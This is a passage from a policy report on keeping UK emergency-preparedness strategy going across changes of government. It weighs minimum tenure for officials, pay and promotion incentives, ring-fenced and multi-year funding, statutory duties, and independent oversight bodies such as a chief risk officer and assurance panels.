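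The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is the main exception so far. On the same day, the Court stopped Trump from removing one of its governors, Lisa Cook, while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) attributes the decision to the Federal Reserve's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* treats it as a narrow ruling about her chance to answer the allegations against her. On either reading, the decision does little to protect an emergency planner from removal.

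A minimum tenure may still be possible in bodies that only advise or coordinate, because the Court accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. The White House pandemic office might be one of these. But a president who can't dismiss an adviser can stop asking for advice, and the office then won't be able to keep a strategy going.

Career officials' protection from removal is also less certain than it was. The Congressional Research Service notes that the justices did not settle whether Congress can still limit the removal of lower-ranking officers, and that their reasoning may affect civil service protections more widely. That could make it easier to remove the staff who hold most of the institutional memory.

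Without removal protection, a fixed term in the United States sets only a maximum time in office. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, intended to outlast any president, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. Congress can still require a minimum number of board members to be present before an agency acts, which gives the Senate some leverage because it can refuse to confirm new members. For an emergency agency, the risk would outweigh this leverage, because a dispute over appointments could leave the agency unable to act during an emergency.

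Parliament faces no such constitutional limit and already gives strong protection to a few officials. The head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only if both Houses agree. This protection suits someone who checks the government's work, but it would be much harder to justify for a director who carries out ministers' policy, because neither voters nor the people they elected could remove that person.

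### What could go wrong

A minimum tenure could keep a weak director in post. The government has admitted a "continued difficulty in identifying and addressing poor performance" among senior officials, and its guidance now expects managers to place about 5% of them in the lowest performance category. If managers treated a minimum tenure as a guarantee, a poor appointment could damage a small unit for three years. A minimum should therefore stop only voluntary moves and leave managers free to remove someone who is doing badly. Managers could also hold a serious review after the first year, while a mistake is still easy to correct.

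Officials may also feel trapped if their job changes. The merger of the COBR Unit and the Resilience Directorate gave one director the work of two, and someone who took the job to do long-term planning might reasonably not want to run crisis meetings at night. The existing exceptions would cover this, but managers who can grant exceptions privately could easily grant too many. Departments could publish the number of exceptions each year, with the reasons, without naming anyone.

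A long commitment may put off good applicants, especially ambitious ones, because promotion usually means changing posts. A three-year minimum would not be unusual, since on the estimate above more than half of senior officials already stay that long. At the same turnover rate, only about 38% would stay five years, so a five-year minimum would require most of them to stay longer than they otherwise would. Nobody has published evidence on whether the existing three-year expectation has reduced applications. It probably hasn't had much effect, because there is no penalty for leaving early.

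Civil Service World's *Sunak has lost the man who would implement Maude’s civil service reforms* found Maude's defence against the charge of politicisation fairly convincing, but argued that the "four-year ticking clock" of a fixed term would itself be damaging. For the final year, a quarter of the term, colleagues know the official is leaving and she may be looking for her next job. If ministers decide whether she stays, she also has a reason not to annoy them.

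The most serious objection is that a minimum tenure would limit ministerial choice. Ministers answer to the public when an emergency goes badly, so they have a fair claim to work with officials they trust. Danny Kruger of Reform UK expects "quite significant change at the top of the civil service" if his party wins power, including more authority for ministers over appointments. Dave Penman, who leads the union for senior civil servants, replied in Civil Service World's *Minister* that Britain had gone through "whole football teams" of secretaries of state in ten years. Changing the permanent secretary each time would be very disruptive.

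Penman's point is strong where ministers change as often as those responsible for resilience have, because an official who had to leave with each of them would barely have learned the job. But the argument doesn't require ministers to keep someone they can't work with. They could remove a head of resilience if they recorded the reason and told the relevant parliamentary committee who was now responsible for each overdue commitment. Starmer could still have parted with Wormald under such a rule, though it would have been harder to do so without an explanation.

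### Two people instead of one

Much of the trouble with minimum tenure comes from relying on one person for all the continuity. A director and a deputy who both know the strategy can cover for each other, provided they don't leave at the same time.

Staggering the terms of two officials, such as a director and a deputy, makes it much more likely that at least one has served a year and has a year left when the government changes. If both start four-year terms on the same day, the chance of this at a random transition is 50%, the same as for one person. If the deputy starts two years after the director, the chance is 100%, because one of them is always in the middle two years of a term. Four years is the shortest term for which staggering two officials can guarantee this. With three-year terms that start 18 months apart, the chance is 67%.

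In practice, resignations would upset the timetable. When one official left early, managers could ask the other to stay another six months, which is easier than asking everyone to stay for five years. The deputy also has to know the work well, because one who handles only staffing and budgets can't brief a new minister on the strategy.

An overlap between outgoing and incoming directors would preserve some of the knowledge that the files leave out. A month's overlap would add only about £9,000 to the salary bill, plus pension and other costs. This assumes a salary of £110,000 a year, the median agreed in 2024–25 for directors whose starting pay needed special approval. The difficulty is recruiting the successor early enough. An agreed end date helps, which is probably the best argument for having one, even if the date can move.

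A sudden removal leaves no time for the outgoing and incoming officials to overlap. When Wormald left with immediate effect, Little, Romeo and the Treasury's James Bowler jointly ran the civil service until Romeo was appointed a week later. All three were experienced and the gap was short, but a resilience unit with one director and no ready deputy would be in a worse position, particularly if the removal came during an emergency.

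Under the guidance described in Parallel Parliament's *Senior Civil Servants* (2026), an official who temporarily fills a higher-grade post should normally do so for no more than six months, with a review every three months. This limits how long a post goes without a permanent holder, but it can also mean that a deputy learns the director's job during a transition and soon hands it to a newcomer. For the few posts most important to the resilience system, departments could choose a likely successor before the vacancy arises and give that person a part in the next national exercise. Appointment on merit would still require an open competition, so the deputy might not get the job, but whoever did would have a colleague who knew what had been done so far.

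## Would better pay and promotion keep officials in these posts?

Under a minimum tenure, officials are expected to stay in a post even when they would earn more by leaving. The alternative is to make staying more attractive, which would be cheap for a few dozen resilience posts and would probably keep some people longer. However, the 2026 pay reforms mostly reward officials for performing well in any post, so they give officials little reason to stay in one.

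### Why officials move

Before 2010, most civil servants got an automatic pay rise each year. Sasse explains in *The government is right to want to reduce civil service turnover* that the government ended this to save money. The rises were expensive and did not depend on performance, but the system that replaced them left managers with little to offer an official who stayed to finish a project.

Promotion also favours people who move. Sasse describes a culture in which people value wide experience and regard those who stay in one area as "duds". The former minister Neil O'Brien, in *What a performance!*, links the Treasury's high turnover to officials generally having to change posts to win promotion. In 2024–25, 20.8% of Treasury staff moved to another department or left the civil service.

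Senior officials have less scope to raise their pay by moving than critics often suggest. Sasse wrote, around 2020, that civil servants could raise their pay by 10% by switching to another team or department. But since 2018–19 the rules have normally barred members of the senior civil service from any rise when they move to a post at the same grade. The UK government's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026) keeps this rule but allows exceptions, which are meant to be rare, for jobs with much greater scale or responsibility.

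A senior official who wants a large rise therefore has to win promotion or leave. Some leave and then come back. Recruitment firms said this "pay tourism" was common, according to the Senior Salaries Review Body's *Forty-Eighth Annual Report on Senior Salaries* (2026). Only outside candidates can negotiate their starting salary, and the typical outside recruit earns more at every grade.

### What a promotion is worth

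The table gives the pay ranges from April 2026 and the new progression payments, which permanently increase salary. The payments are slightly smaller for officials who are more than three-quarters of the way up their range.

| Grade | Pay range | If rated "achieving" | If rated "high performing" | If rated "exceeding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy director | £86,000–£117,800 | £1,000 | £2,000 | £3,000 |
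| Director | £105,000–£162,500 | £1,500 | £2,500 | £3,500 |
| Director-general | £135,000–£208,100 | £2,000 | £3,000 | £4,000 |

Suppose a deputy director earned £90,000 in March 2026 and her managers rated her "high performing". The 2.5% general rise takes her salary to £92,250, and the progression payment takes it to £94,250. She keeps that salary if she moves to another deputy director post. If she is promoted to director, she starts at that grade's minimum of £105,000, because a 10% rise would leave her below it.

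Promotion is therefore worth £10,750 a year to her. If she stayed, she would need more than five years of "high performing" payments to gain as much. Even then she would still be behind, because a director with the same rating gets £2,500 a year, compared with her £2,000.

The government wants to keep raising the minimum salary for each grade, which helps the lowest-paid officials without making them change posts. But a higher minimum can also increase the pay rise that comes with promotion. If the director's minimum had stayed at £100,000, promotion would have been worth at most £9,425 to the official in this example.

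### Pay that rises in the job

The Review Body wanted pay progression to reward "the acquisition and development of skills and expertise", but the government based it on performance ratings. Officials don't have to show that they know more than they did a year ago, or that they have stayed in the same post. Those who move to another department keep the payment if they have a rating from their old one.

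The UK government's *Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister rewards the doers not the talkers* says that senior officials' pay rises will depend for the first time on whether they deliver. In practice, nearly everyone will qualify, since managers rated 98% of deputy directors as "achieving" or better in 2024–25. That may help retention, because most officials can now expect some reward without a promotion, but it's a weak way to single out expertise.

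The payments cost 1% of the senior pay bill, or about £10 million a year. Under the guidance, the scheme will be reviewed every year and should not be expected to be permanent, so an official deciding whether to stay for five years can't count on five payments. The Cabinet Office proposed to test the scheme for two years before evaluating it, so good evidence about its effect on tenure is unlikely before 2028.

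Officials at the top of their pay range gain nothing from pay progression. In April 2025 about 325 senior officials, or 4.8%, were at or above their maximum. Outside recruits are much more likely to be near or above the maximum because they negotiated a high salary when they joined. At deputy director level, about 24% of them were in this position, compared with 3% of internal recruits. An emergency planner hired from a power company could therefore have less to gain by staying than a colleague who had always worked in Whitehall.

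The Government Commercial Organisation, which employs specialists in buying and managing contracts, puts candidates through an assessment centre and uses the result to help decide their pay scale. In April 2025 its own scale for the equivalent of a deputy director ran from £101,000 to £131,000, compared with £81,000 to £117,800 on the ordinary scale. A similar assessment could test how well officials run a crisis response or judge a department's emergency plans.

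Wales and Scotland already had pay progression for senior officials. On the Welsh Government's 2025 scale, a deputy director's pay rose from £81,000 to £95,544 in two annual steps, a gain of 18%. Deputy directors in the Scottish Government started higher, at £93,667, and rose to £97,451 in three steps. Researchers could compare how long officials stay under the three systems, though they would have to allow for the larger number of government jobs in London. Sasse thinks that rapid turnover is only really a problem in London, and that officials elsewhere often stay too long because they have nowhere else to go.

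### Allowances for critical roles

The civil service already has the payment best suited to a few resilience posts, the Pivotal Role Allowance. A department can pay it to a deputy director or director whose job is critical to the department's goals, whose skills are scarce in the civil service and whose departure would do disproportionate harm. The department must pay it in instalments tied to milestones, and stop when the official leaves the role. An individual allowance has no limit, but a department's allowances together should not exceed 0.5% of its senior pay bill.

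This comes to roughly £400,000 a year for the Cabinet Office, assuming its 580 senior officials in April 2025 cost the average amount. Money is clearly not the main obstacle, because paying the holders of 30 senior resilience posts across all departments an extra £10,750 a year each, the value of the promotion in the example, would cost about £320,000 a year plus employers' national insurance.

An allowance of this size would still be worth less than promotion. It doesn't count towards a pension, whereas each year of earning £10,750 more in salary would add about £250 to the official's annual pension. It also doesn't move the official to a higher grade with a higher pay range.

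The final condition, a "genuine flight risk", is the harder problem. The department needs evidence that the official is looking for another job or that someone is trying to recruit her, so a director who intends to see a pandemic strategy through to 2030 doesn't qualify. This stops departments from paying extra to people who would have stayed anyway, but it also encourages officials to look for other jobs.

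The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect infrastructure and government networks, offered retention payments to keep people with scarce cyber skills. In 2025 the inspector general of its parent department found that the agency had managed the scheme badly and had paid people whose jobs were not directly related to cyber security. If a whole workforce receives such a payment as a normal part of salary, it no longer targets the people the agency most needs to keep.

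In 2025 the British government set aside 0.5% of the senior pay bill for "anomalies", including acute skills gaps. The Review Body later asked how departments had used this money and whether it had worked. It received no clear or compelling evidence, so it did not recommend the fund for 2026. A resilience allowance would need better records from the start, including how long officials in similar posts who don't receive it stay.

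### Bonuses

Bonuses are more common than allowances. In 2025, 36% of deputy directors received an end-of-year bonus, typically £5,000, and 28% received a smaller one during the year. Departments may spend up to 3.3% of the senior pay bill on bonuses but spent only about 2%, or £19.5 million.

In May 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones said in a statement that he intended to award "higher, but fewer" bonuses (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The largest single award during the year doubled from £5,000 to £10,000. A department can award an official up to £25,000 in total for a year's work without Treasury approval.

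None of this depends on length of service. However, departments may pay a top performer's bonus in stages, which the guidance recommends for projects with clear milestones. A department could pay a resilience director part of her bonus when ministers approve an action plan after a national exercise, and the rest when an independent team confirms that the work is done. Without independent confirmation, officials could earn the money by writing easy milestones.

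Many senior officials dislike the existing system. They told the Review Body it was opaque and sometimes divisive, and that a bonus depended on how well an official's manager argued for it. Some would happily have given up bonuses in return for progression. In a 2025 survey by the FDA and Prospect, two civil service unions, 75% of respondents saw no clear link between performance and pay. Only 556 people answered, about 7% of the senior civil service, and unhappy members may have been more likely to reply.

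Performance bonuses also suit emergency planners poorly, because managers, like voters, notice a good response to a flood more easily than good preparation for a power failure that never happens. Rewarding visible achievements could draw ambitious people towards crisis response and away from preparation.

### Promotion in the same job

A grade normally belongs to the job, not the person, so to promote an expert without moving her, a department has to decide that her job deserves a higher grade. This happens more often than the rules intend. The Review Body heard that departments now grade jobs higher than they graded similar ones in the past, and noted that controls on grading seemed much looser than controls on salaries.

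The Institute for Government blames pay restraint for grade inflation in the civil service. The senior civil service grew by 71.5% between 2015 and 2025. Its pay bill more than doubled to £993 million, while the average salary fell by 13% after inflation. Some of this growth came from new work, but a government that won't raise an expert's pay in her present grade may also promote her to keep her, and then have an extra director to pay.

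A better arrangement would let a few specialists hold a higher personal grade while they stayed in the same work. A deputy director who had led planning for power failures for four years could become a director by showing greater expertise, without managing more people. The department would need an outside assessor, since managers have a reason to recommend their own staff. It would also need to withdraw the higher pay if she moved to unrelated work, because otherwise the grade would help her to leave.

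Low pay for senior officials may accidentally keep some experts in the grades below. In 2025, 22% of officials in the grade just below deputy director already earned more than the deputy director's minimum of £81,000. Officials in that grade can also get flexible hours and paid overtime, which most senior officials can't. An experienced planner may sensibly refuse promotion and keep doing detailed work. The department keeps her knowledge but has fewer experienced people to choose from when it needs a new deputy director.

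### A career in resilience

Officials could keep changing jobs and still use their knowledge of resilience if more of their moves were between resilience posts. Someone might plan for cyber attacks in a lead department, work with a local resilience forum and then join the COBR Directorate. She would still leave each job, but her successors would know where to reach her with questions.

Britain has begun to create training for such a career. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office said the UK Resilience Academy had developed new "career pathways", which it described in terms of training and education. It didn't say that completing one would lead to higher pay or a better chance of promotion. Without either, ambitious officials have a reason to take the training and use it to get a job elsewhere.

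Resilience also lacks the standing of an established profession. The Review Body's breakdown of senior officials by profession includes tax, property and internal audit, but not resilience. This matters because the head of a profession advises on specialist allowances and must approve exceptions to the pay rules. A resilience official probably has to rely on the head of policy or security, who may know little about emergency planning. The academy's standards for senior leaders could form the basis of a recognised qualification, and departments could prefer people who hold it.

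The number of posts limits promotion. The COBR Directorate has only one director, so most people on the pathway would never get that job. A career closed to outsiders could also leave planners sharing the same mistaken assumption, as most British planners did about influenza. Departments should keep some senior posts open to scientists, engineers and people from local government.

### What Romeo promised

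The head of the civil service agrees that its incentives are wrong. In June 2026 she discussed turnover and pay with a committee of MPs, which Civil Service World covered under the headline *Curiosity and ‘crazy’ pay incentives* (2026). In her lecture *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, given at the London School of Economics on 10 November, Romeo (2026) said that almost every problem the state faces involves setting incentives.

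UA.News' *Antonia Romeo announces changes to UK civil service performance assessment* summarises the Guardian's report of the lecture. Romeo said the civil service should encourage valuable expertise and persistence in seeing work through. She promised to train managers to reward the people who make the most difference, and wanted fewer officials to move to similar posts for higher pay.

The 2.5% rise, the progression payments and the larger bonuses had been decided six months earlier. In the lecture, Romeo described the larger bonuses as only a beginning. Press accounts mention no new pay rule and no numerical target for reducing turnover. EconoTimes' *UK Civil Service Chief Seeks Pay Reform to Address Staff Turnover* (2026) reports that a wider review of pay, recruitment and the structure of the civil service, launched in July, should finish before summer 2027.

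The promised stricter rule on pay for sideways moves would have little effect on senior officials, who already get no rise for a level move unless someone approves an exception. It could matter more in the lower grades. To keep directors and deputy directors in post, Romeo would have to reduce the advantage of promotion or improve the reward for staying. The Institute for Government welcomed her focus on incentives but, in the summary of *Antonia Romeo now needs reforms to match her rhetoric*, called for urgent reform to follow.

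### What money can't fix

The unions have long objected to treating turnover as a problem on its own. When the Institute for Government published its estimate of the cost of turnover in 2019, Dave Penman of the FDA union agreed that turnover was too high in some critical areas, but warned against "sticking plasters" for a small, select group when the whole pay system needed reform. He also doubted that the Treasury would pay for it. Lord O'Donnell, a former cabinet secretary, said at the report's launch that turnover was "fundamentally an issue of pay".

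Penman's warning applies to an allowance for 30 resilience posts. Their colleagues would notice, and the officials who do most of the daily planning would get nothing. The 2026 progression payments also leave out most officials, since the senior civil service is only 1.3% of the civil service. The FDA welcomed the payments but said that progression for other grades was still its top pay priority. However, reforming pay for everyone could take many years, and the government doesn't expect to finish its current plans until 2030. A small scheme could start sooner, provided it wasn't used as a reason to abandon wider reform.

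It is also uncertain how much pay contributes to turnover. In exit interviews in 2024–25, 70% of senior officials said pay was a significant factor in their resignation. That figure is based on about 67 people, because departments interviewed or surveyed only 42% of the 160 recorded as resigning. Exit interviews also cover only people who leave the civil service. About twice as many senior officials changed jobs within it that year as resigned, and their reasons may be different.

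Comparing professions doesn't show whether higher pay keeps officials in post either. Directors in digital and data jobs had a median salary of £140,000, the highest of any profession at that grade, against an overall median of £117,600. Yet 8.8% of senior digital officials resigned in 2024–25, compared with 3.7% of all senior officials. They may have left because private companies offered more. If so, whether officials stay depends on how their pay compares with their other offers, which may be very good for someone who knows how to restart an electricity grid.

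In the civil service's own 2025 survey, 63% of senior officials said their workload was acceptable, down from 66% a year earlier. The union survey found that 39% worked at least 11 hours a week beyond their contracts. A director who runs night-time crisis meetings and is also supposed to write a ten-year plan might value a second deputy more than a bonus.

Status matters too, though the evidence is mixed. In the union survey, 69% of respondents felt valued by ministers. But recruitment firms told the Review Body that outside candidates worried senior government jobs could damage their reputations, and that the pay didn't make up for the risk. This risk is unusually high in resilience, where an official may spend years on work that nobody notices and then have to defend it at a public inquiry.

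The Review Body's figures don't show how many officials leave because ministers have lost interest in their work. An official who can no longer get a meeting about her strategy has a good reason to look for another job, whatever she earns. An allowance might persuade her to stay, and the next minister could then ask her about the plan, but until then she would be waiting for decisions that only ministers can make.

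## Can multi-year funding, law or an independent body keep a strategy going?

Tenure rules and better pay can keep officials in post, but ministers can still cut a strategy's budget or ignore its deadlines. Reformers have proposed multi-year funding, legal duties and independent bodies to restrain ministers. A determined government can undo any of these, so their value depends on how many people would have to agree to the change and how many would notice it.

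### How budgets are set

The Treasury sets departments' budgets in spending reviews, with one limit for day-to-day spending and another for investment, such as buildings and equipment. Reviews usually cover about three years, but the 2019 review was cut to one year because of Brexit, and the 2020 review because of Covid-19. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to March 2029, a few months before the latest date for the next general election.

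However, Parliament approves the money only one year at a time, and a chancellor can revise the plans for later years. On 29 July 2024, less than four weeks after Labour won the election, Rachel Reeves cancelled several inherited projects and told departments to find savings that financial year, a third of which had already passed. She said the Conservatives had never funded the projects.

A settlement also protects a department's total budget better than it protects any one item. Suppose a health minister has to save £20 million by the spring. Closing clinics would bring protests within days, but letting some protective equipment expire without replacing it might bring no complaints for years. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the House of Lords committee of 2021 that departments "tend not to invest serious money in what might happen but might not".

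Ministers can make it harder to divert preparedness money by ring-fencing it, so that the department may spend it only on preparedness. A health minister would then have to lift the restriction openly before using the money elsewhere. Ring-fencing can also protect the wrong priorities. If ministers had ring-fenced the budget for the 2011 influenza strategy, officials would have found it harder to spend the money on preparing for other diseases.

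### One-year and three-year grants

Preparedness funding has little protection within a general budget. Councils' emergency planning spending fell by 35% after inflation between 2009–10 and 2018–19, according to figures cited by the House of Lords committee. The Civil Contingencies Act required councils to plan for emergencies throughout that period, but this duty did not protect the budget.

The government gave England's 38 forums £7.5 million for 2021–22, and then £22 million for the three years to March 2025. Both grants were worth just under £200,000 a year per forum, enough for two or three staff. The longer grant made it safer to take on staff, because it is hard to recruit a good planner for a job that may end in March. A forum with one year's funding can still hire a consultant or run an exercise.

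The three-year grant continued as Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer each became prime minister. It expired nine months after the 2024 election, while Starmer's ministers were still reviewing resilience. A grant that ended 18 months after the latest possible election date would give a new government more time to decide what to do next.

The five areas testing chief resilience officers have a similar problem. The posts are meant to be permanent, but the Cabinet Office progress report of July 2026 gives a funding figure only for 2026–27. Employers can't tell from the report who will pay the salaries after that.

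The 2021 committee wanted ring-fenced money for the forums. But a forum is a partnership with no legal existence of its own, so one of its members, usually a council, would still have to hold the money and employ the staff.

### A spending target

The committee also wanted the Treasury to change how it judges spending on prevention. When officials assess a project, they discount future benefits, so £1 saved in 20 years counts for less than £1 saved now. Suppose a £2 billion flood barrier would prevent an average of £100 million of damage a year for 50 years. The savings add up to £5 billion. At the rates in force when the committee reported (3.5% a year, falling to 3% after 30 years), they would count as only about £2.4 billion, and the barrier would only narrowly pass the assessment.

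Discounting matters much less when costs and benefits arrive together, as when a department renews a stockpile every year. The committee's criticism is therefore strongest for large investments that take decades to pay off.

To counter the Treasury's caution, the committee proposed a flexible spending target for resilience, based on what an independent office thought the country needed. Lord Harris had complained that the public could see the government spending £5 billion or £6 billion on floods but couldn't tell whether that was the right amount.

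The government can't easily set a target without knowing what it already spends. In December 2023 the National Audit Office found that ministers lacked a clear view of spending on resilience to extreme weather. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who follow up the auditors' work, raised the same problem in 2024. Officials looked more closely at departments' resilience spending for the 2025 review, but the Cabinet Office report a year later gives no total.

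A total would also be easy to manipulate. Departments could meet a target by relabelling ordinary work as resilience, since it is unclear whether things like a new hospital generator or a cyber security team should count.

Even a target in law can be weak. A 2015 Act requires the government to spend 0.7% of national income on overseas aid. Ministers were able to cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 without repealing the Act, because its only sanction is that a minister has to explain the shortfall to Parliament. One minister resigned over the cut, and Conservative rebels helped to force a vote, which the government won by 35 votes. A resilience target would have fewer influential supporters than aid, which large charities and former prime ministers defend.

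### Finland's emergency supply fund

Finland pays for its emergency stockpiles largely outside the ordinary state budget. Buyers of fuel and electricity pay a levy, traditionally about two-thirds of a cent on a litre of petrol, into the National Emergency Supply Fund. For many years the levy raised a little over €40 million a year. The fund has built up about €2 billion in assets, much of it stored goods.

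The National Emergency Supply Agency manages the fund under the economy ministry, and its board includes business people as well as officials. Ministers set the overall goals for what the country should be able to supply in a crisis. The fund therefore isn't independent of the government, but its managers don't have to compete with hospitals and schools for money every year.

The Finnish parliament could abolish the levy or take money from the fund. Taking money from the fund would be embarrassing and would raise less cash than the fund's value suggests, because someone would have to sell its grain and fuel. Cutting the levy would be easier to defend, particularly when fuel prices are high. Even if parliament leaves the levy alone, its income from petrol and diesel will shrink as drivers switch to electric cars.

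Britain already has earmarked levies. Since 2016 home insurers have paid one to support Flood Re, a scheme that keeps insurance affordable for houses at high risk of flooding. A levy on electricity bills could similarly pay for equipment to restart the grid. But poor households would pay as much as rich ones that used the same amount of electricity, and ministers would have to introduce the levy while people were worried about the cost of living.

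A protected fund is best suited to things that need regular renewal. It doesn't help much with planning or exercises, which are usually short of people and ministers' attention. Secure funding also doesn't guarantee good purchases, as Finland's faulty masks showed in 2020.

### A duty to publish and a duty to deliver

The Climate Change Act 2008 is the best British test of whether law can keep long-term work going. It contains a duty to publish plans for adapting to climate change and a much stronger duty to cut emissions. Both duties have applied to the same governments, and the same independent adviser, the Climate Change Committee, has monitored both.

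For adaptation, the Act requires ministers to publish a risk assessment every five years, followed by a programme for dealing with the risks. A Labour government passed the Act, and three Conservative prime ministers published the programmes, in 2013, 2018 and 2023, so on this measure the law worked well.

The results have been poor. In its two-yearly progress report of April 2025, the Climate Change Committee assessed more than 40 things the country needed to achieve, such as protecting homes from flooding, and did not rate delivery as good on any of them. Campaigners challenged the 2023 programme in the High Court but lost in October 2024. The Act left ministers wide discretion over their objectives, and vague objectives are hard to enforce.

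Ministers have a legal duty to keep Britain's emissions within a series of five-year limits. The country met the first three. Judges ordered the government to rewrite its plans for cutting emissions in 2022 and again in 2024, after campaigners showed that ministers had approved them without enough information about whether they would work.

The comparison suggests that a law can keep a series of documents going for decades without getting much of the work in them done. It is an imperfect comparison, because recession and the pandemic reduced emissions regardless of the law, and closing coal power stations was cheaper than protecting every vulnerable town from floods. Emissions have also had far more public attention.

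A duty to deliver resilience would be harder to write because preparedness has no unit of measurement comparable to tonnes of carbon, though officials can count some parts of it. LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats* mentions an existing requirement for an eight-week reserve of certain medicines. Parliament could set similar minimums for other stocks, or require ministers to complete the main actions from a national exercise by a fixed date unless they publish a reason for dropping them.

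But specific rules can create false confidence. In August 2019 heavy rain partly destroyed the spillway at Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire, and about 1,500 people had to leave their homes. The reservoir complied fully with the law. David Balmforth, the engineer who led the review, told the House of Lords committee that the spillway should have coped with a flood expected once in 10,000 years but failed in one expected about once in 100.

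During the emergency, the police relied on a plan that showed where the water would go and which roads to close. No law required the local resilience forum to write it, but the forum happened to have done so with surplus money. The chief constable wanted such plans to become compulsory. That seems sensible, but a forum with only enough money for its legal duties may not produce other useful plans that the law does not require.

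### What it costs to drop a legal duty

Parliament can repeal any duty it creates, but trying to do so can damage a government politically. Scottish law required a 75% cut in emissions by 2030. In April 2024 ministers in Edinburgh admitted that they couldn't meet the target and said they would change the law. This infuriated the Scottish Greens, who shared power with the Scottish National Party, and helped to end their agreement. Humza Yousaf resigned as first minister 11 days after the announcement, although the parties had been arguing about other things too.

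The target was still dropped. The Climate Change Act may also be less secure than it once looked. Kemi Badenoch promised in October 2025 that a Conservative government would repeal it, although her party had supported it in 2008.

If the law requires a government to publish a plan, the government can avoid this trouble by publishing a thin one. Nobody has to resign, and only specialists are likely to compare the new plan with the old one.

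### The chief risk officer

In 2021 two proposals for independent oversight appeared within months of each other. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, based his on a system that banks use. The people who run each part of a bank manage its risks, a central team oversees them, and auditors check both. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, applied this to the British government:

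| Line | Who would do the work | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risks | Eight units inside departments, for AI, biological security, the electricity grid and other subjects | 24 | £2.08 million |
| Overseeing them | A chief risk officer and an Office for Risk Management | 11 | £999,000 |
| Checking both | A National Extreme Risks Institute, legally independent of government | 13 | £1.02 million |

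Ord put the cost of the three lines at £4.12 million a year. He added £4.14 million for the first changes the chief risk officer might make, such as hiring AI experts, which gives the often-quoted total of £8.26 million. This was a minimum, because he left several of the more expensive ideas, including free computing power for AI safety researchers, for the new units to cost later.

The chief risk officer would have had the power to make ministers responsible for particular risks and hold them to account. Like a bank's risk officer, this person would have answered to both the cabinet secretary and the head of the independent institute, who would have chaired an oversight committee. Someone outside the government would then have kept asking questions even if the cabinet secretary lost interest.

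The arrangement would have made it unclear who was in charge. British officials normally answer to ministers, who answer to Parliament. If a power failure lasted two weeks, the energy secretary could blame the chief risk officer for approving the plan, and the chief risk officer could blame the department for not carrying it out. To avoid this, a minister would have to remain responsible for every risk, and the officer would report publicly whether the minister had done what was promised.

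The units Ord proposed inside departments would also have been easy to disrupt. He suggested putting the AI unit in the business and energy department, which Sunak abolished in 2023. The unit would probably have moved to the new science and technology department and then moved again in Andy Burnham's reorganisation. Bodies outside government can close too, as the Oxford institute where Ord wrote the paper did in 2024.

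The House of Lords committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a government chief risk officer, which would set standards, audit departments against them and publish its own analysis. Ministers would sign off annual reports on their departments' readiness, and Parliament would debate them. At the time, Roger Hargreaves described the Cabinet Office's approach to departments as "carrot rather than stick".

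The committee chose not to ask for a resilience minister. Sir Oliver Letwin, who had chaired resilience meetings for David Cameron, told it that neither a minister nor a ministry would ever solve the problem. He thought such a minister would never be senior enough to make the chancellor and prime minister spend money on something that wasn't happening.

His argument also applies to an independent office, which could report that a stockpile was half empty but couldn't pay to fill it. Its advantage over a minister is that it could keep reporting the shortage after a reshuffle.

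### The statutory body that ministers refused

After Covid-19, Baroness Hallett recommended an independent body that would assess how ready the UK was for the largest emergencies, advise its four governments and recommend what capacity they needed. She wanted an Act of Parliament to establish it, and a temporary version within a year.

The UK Government agreed in 2025 that it needed more outside scrutiny, partly to guard against groupthink. But it did not think this required a new statutory body, because the National Audit Office, the Public Accounts Committee and panels of experts on the national risk assessment already examined its work. It also refused to abolish the lead-department model, arguing that duplicating departments' responsibilities at the centre could cause confusion.

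Both points have some merit. A new body would take time to recruit people who understood the electricity grid or infectious disease, and departments would spend time answering its questions. But the auditors and MPs cover the whole of government, so they can look at resilience only occasionally. The experts on the risk assessment mainly judge how likely and harmful an event would be. None of them regularly checks whether each department has finished what it promised. The objection about duplication is also weaker against Hallett's body than against a central planning agency, because hers would advise and assess without taking over any department's plans.

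### The assurance panels

The UK Government offered a less formal alternative. The Cabinet Office would instruct the UK Resilience Academy to convene a panel for each of the most serious risks in turn, with a chair from outside government. Panel members would read the plans, interview the main officials and recommend improvements. The government would publish their conclusions and what it had done in response, except where security prevented it.

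A specialist panel could work quite well. It can examine a pandemic plan in more depth than a general auditor, and it needs no legislation. Publishing its findings would give journalists and MPs something to follow up.

But the Cabinet Office helps write the plans and also decides when the panels sit. The panels were due to begin work in April 2026. In a July report, the Cabinet Office said it had run a pilot in December 2025 "ahead of launching the full programme", and listed the panels as something it had "committed to convene". So the main programme had probably missed its start date, although the Cabinet Office didn't say so in the report.

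Examining the risks one at a time also leaves long gaps. If there were ten risks and the panels covered two a year, each plan would be examined only once every five years. In that time, a department could have several ministers and a new director. The Cabinet Office could reduce this problem by publishing a timetable and asking each chair to return after a year to check what had changed.

The UK Government also said that publishing the findings of a national exercise could take up to 12 months, instead of the three that Hallett wanted. A long delay gives officials time to remove sensitive details, but makes it more likely that the ministers who took part will have left their posts.

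### Two inquiries in five years

The 2021 committee thought Parliament had been too passive about resilience. It wanted an annual debate on the national risk assessment in both Houses and a permanent joint committee with access to the classified version. Parliament never set up the permanent committee, but the House of Lords appointed another temporary one, chaired by Baroness Coussins, in January 2026, as the Hazards Forum noted in its evidence.

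The new committee published *Are we ready?* on 16 November 2026. Several of its main proposals, listed in *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (Raj, 2026), resemble those made five years earlier.

| Subject | 2021 committee | 2026 committee |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Independent office under a chief risk officer | Cabinet minister solely for resilience, with a chief resilience officer at permanent secretary level |
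| Reporting to Parliament | Annual debate in both Houses | Annual statement by the prime minister |
| Local resilience forums | Legal status and ring-fenced money | Legal status and sustainable funding |
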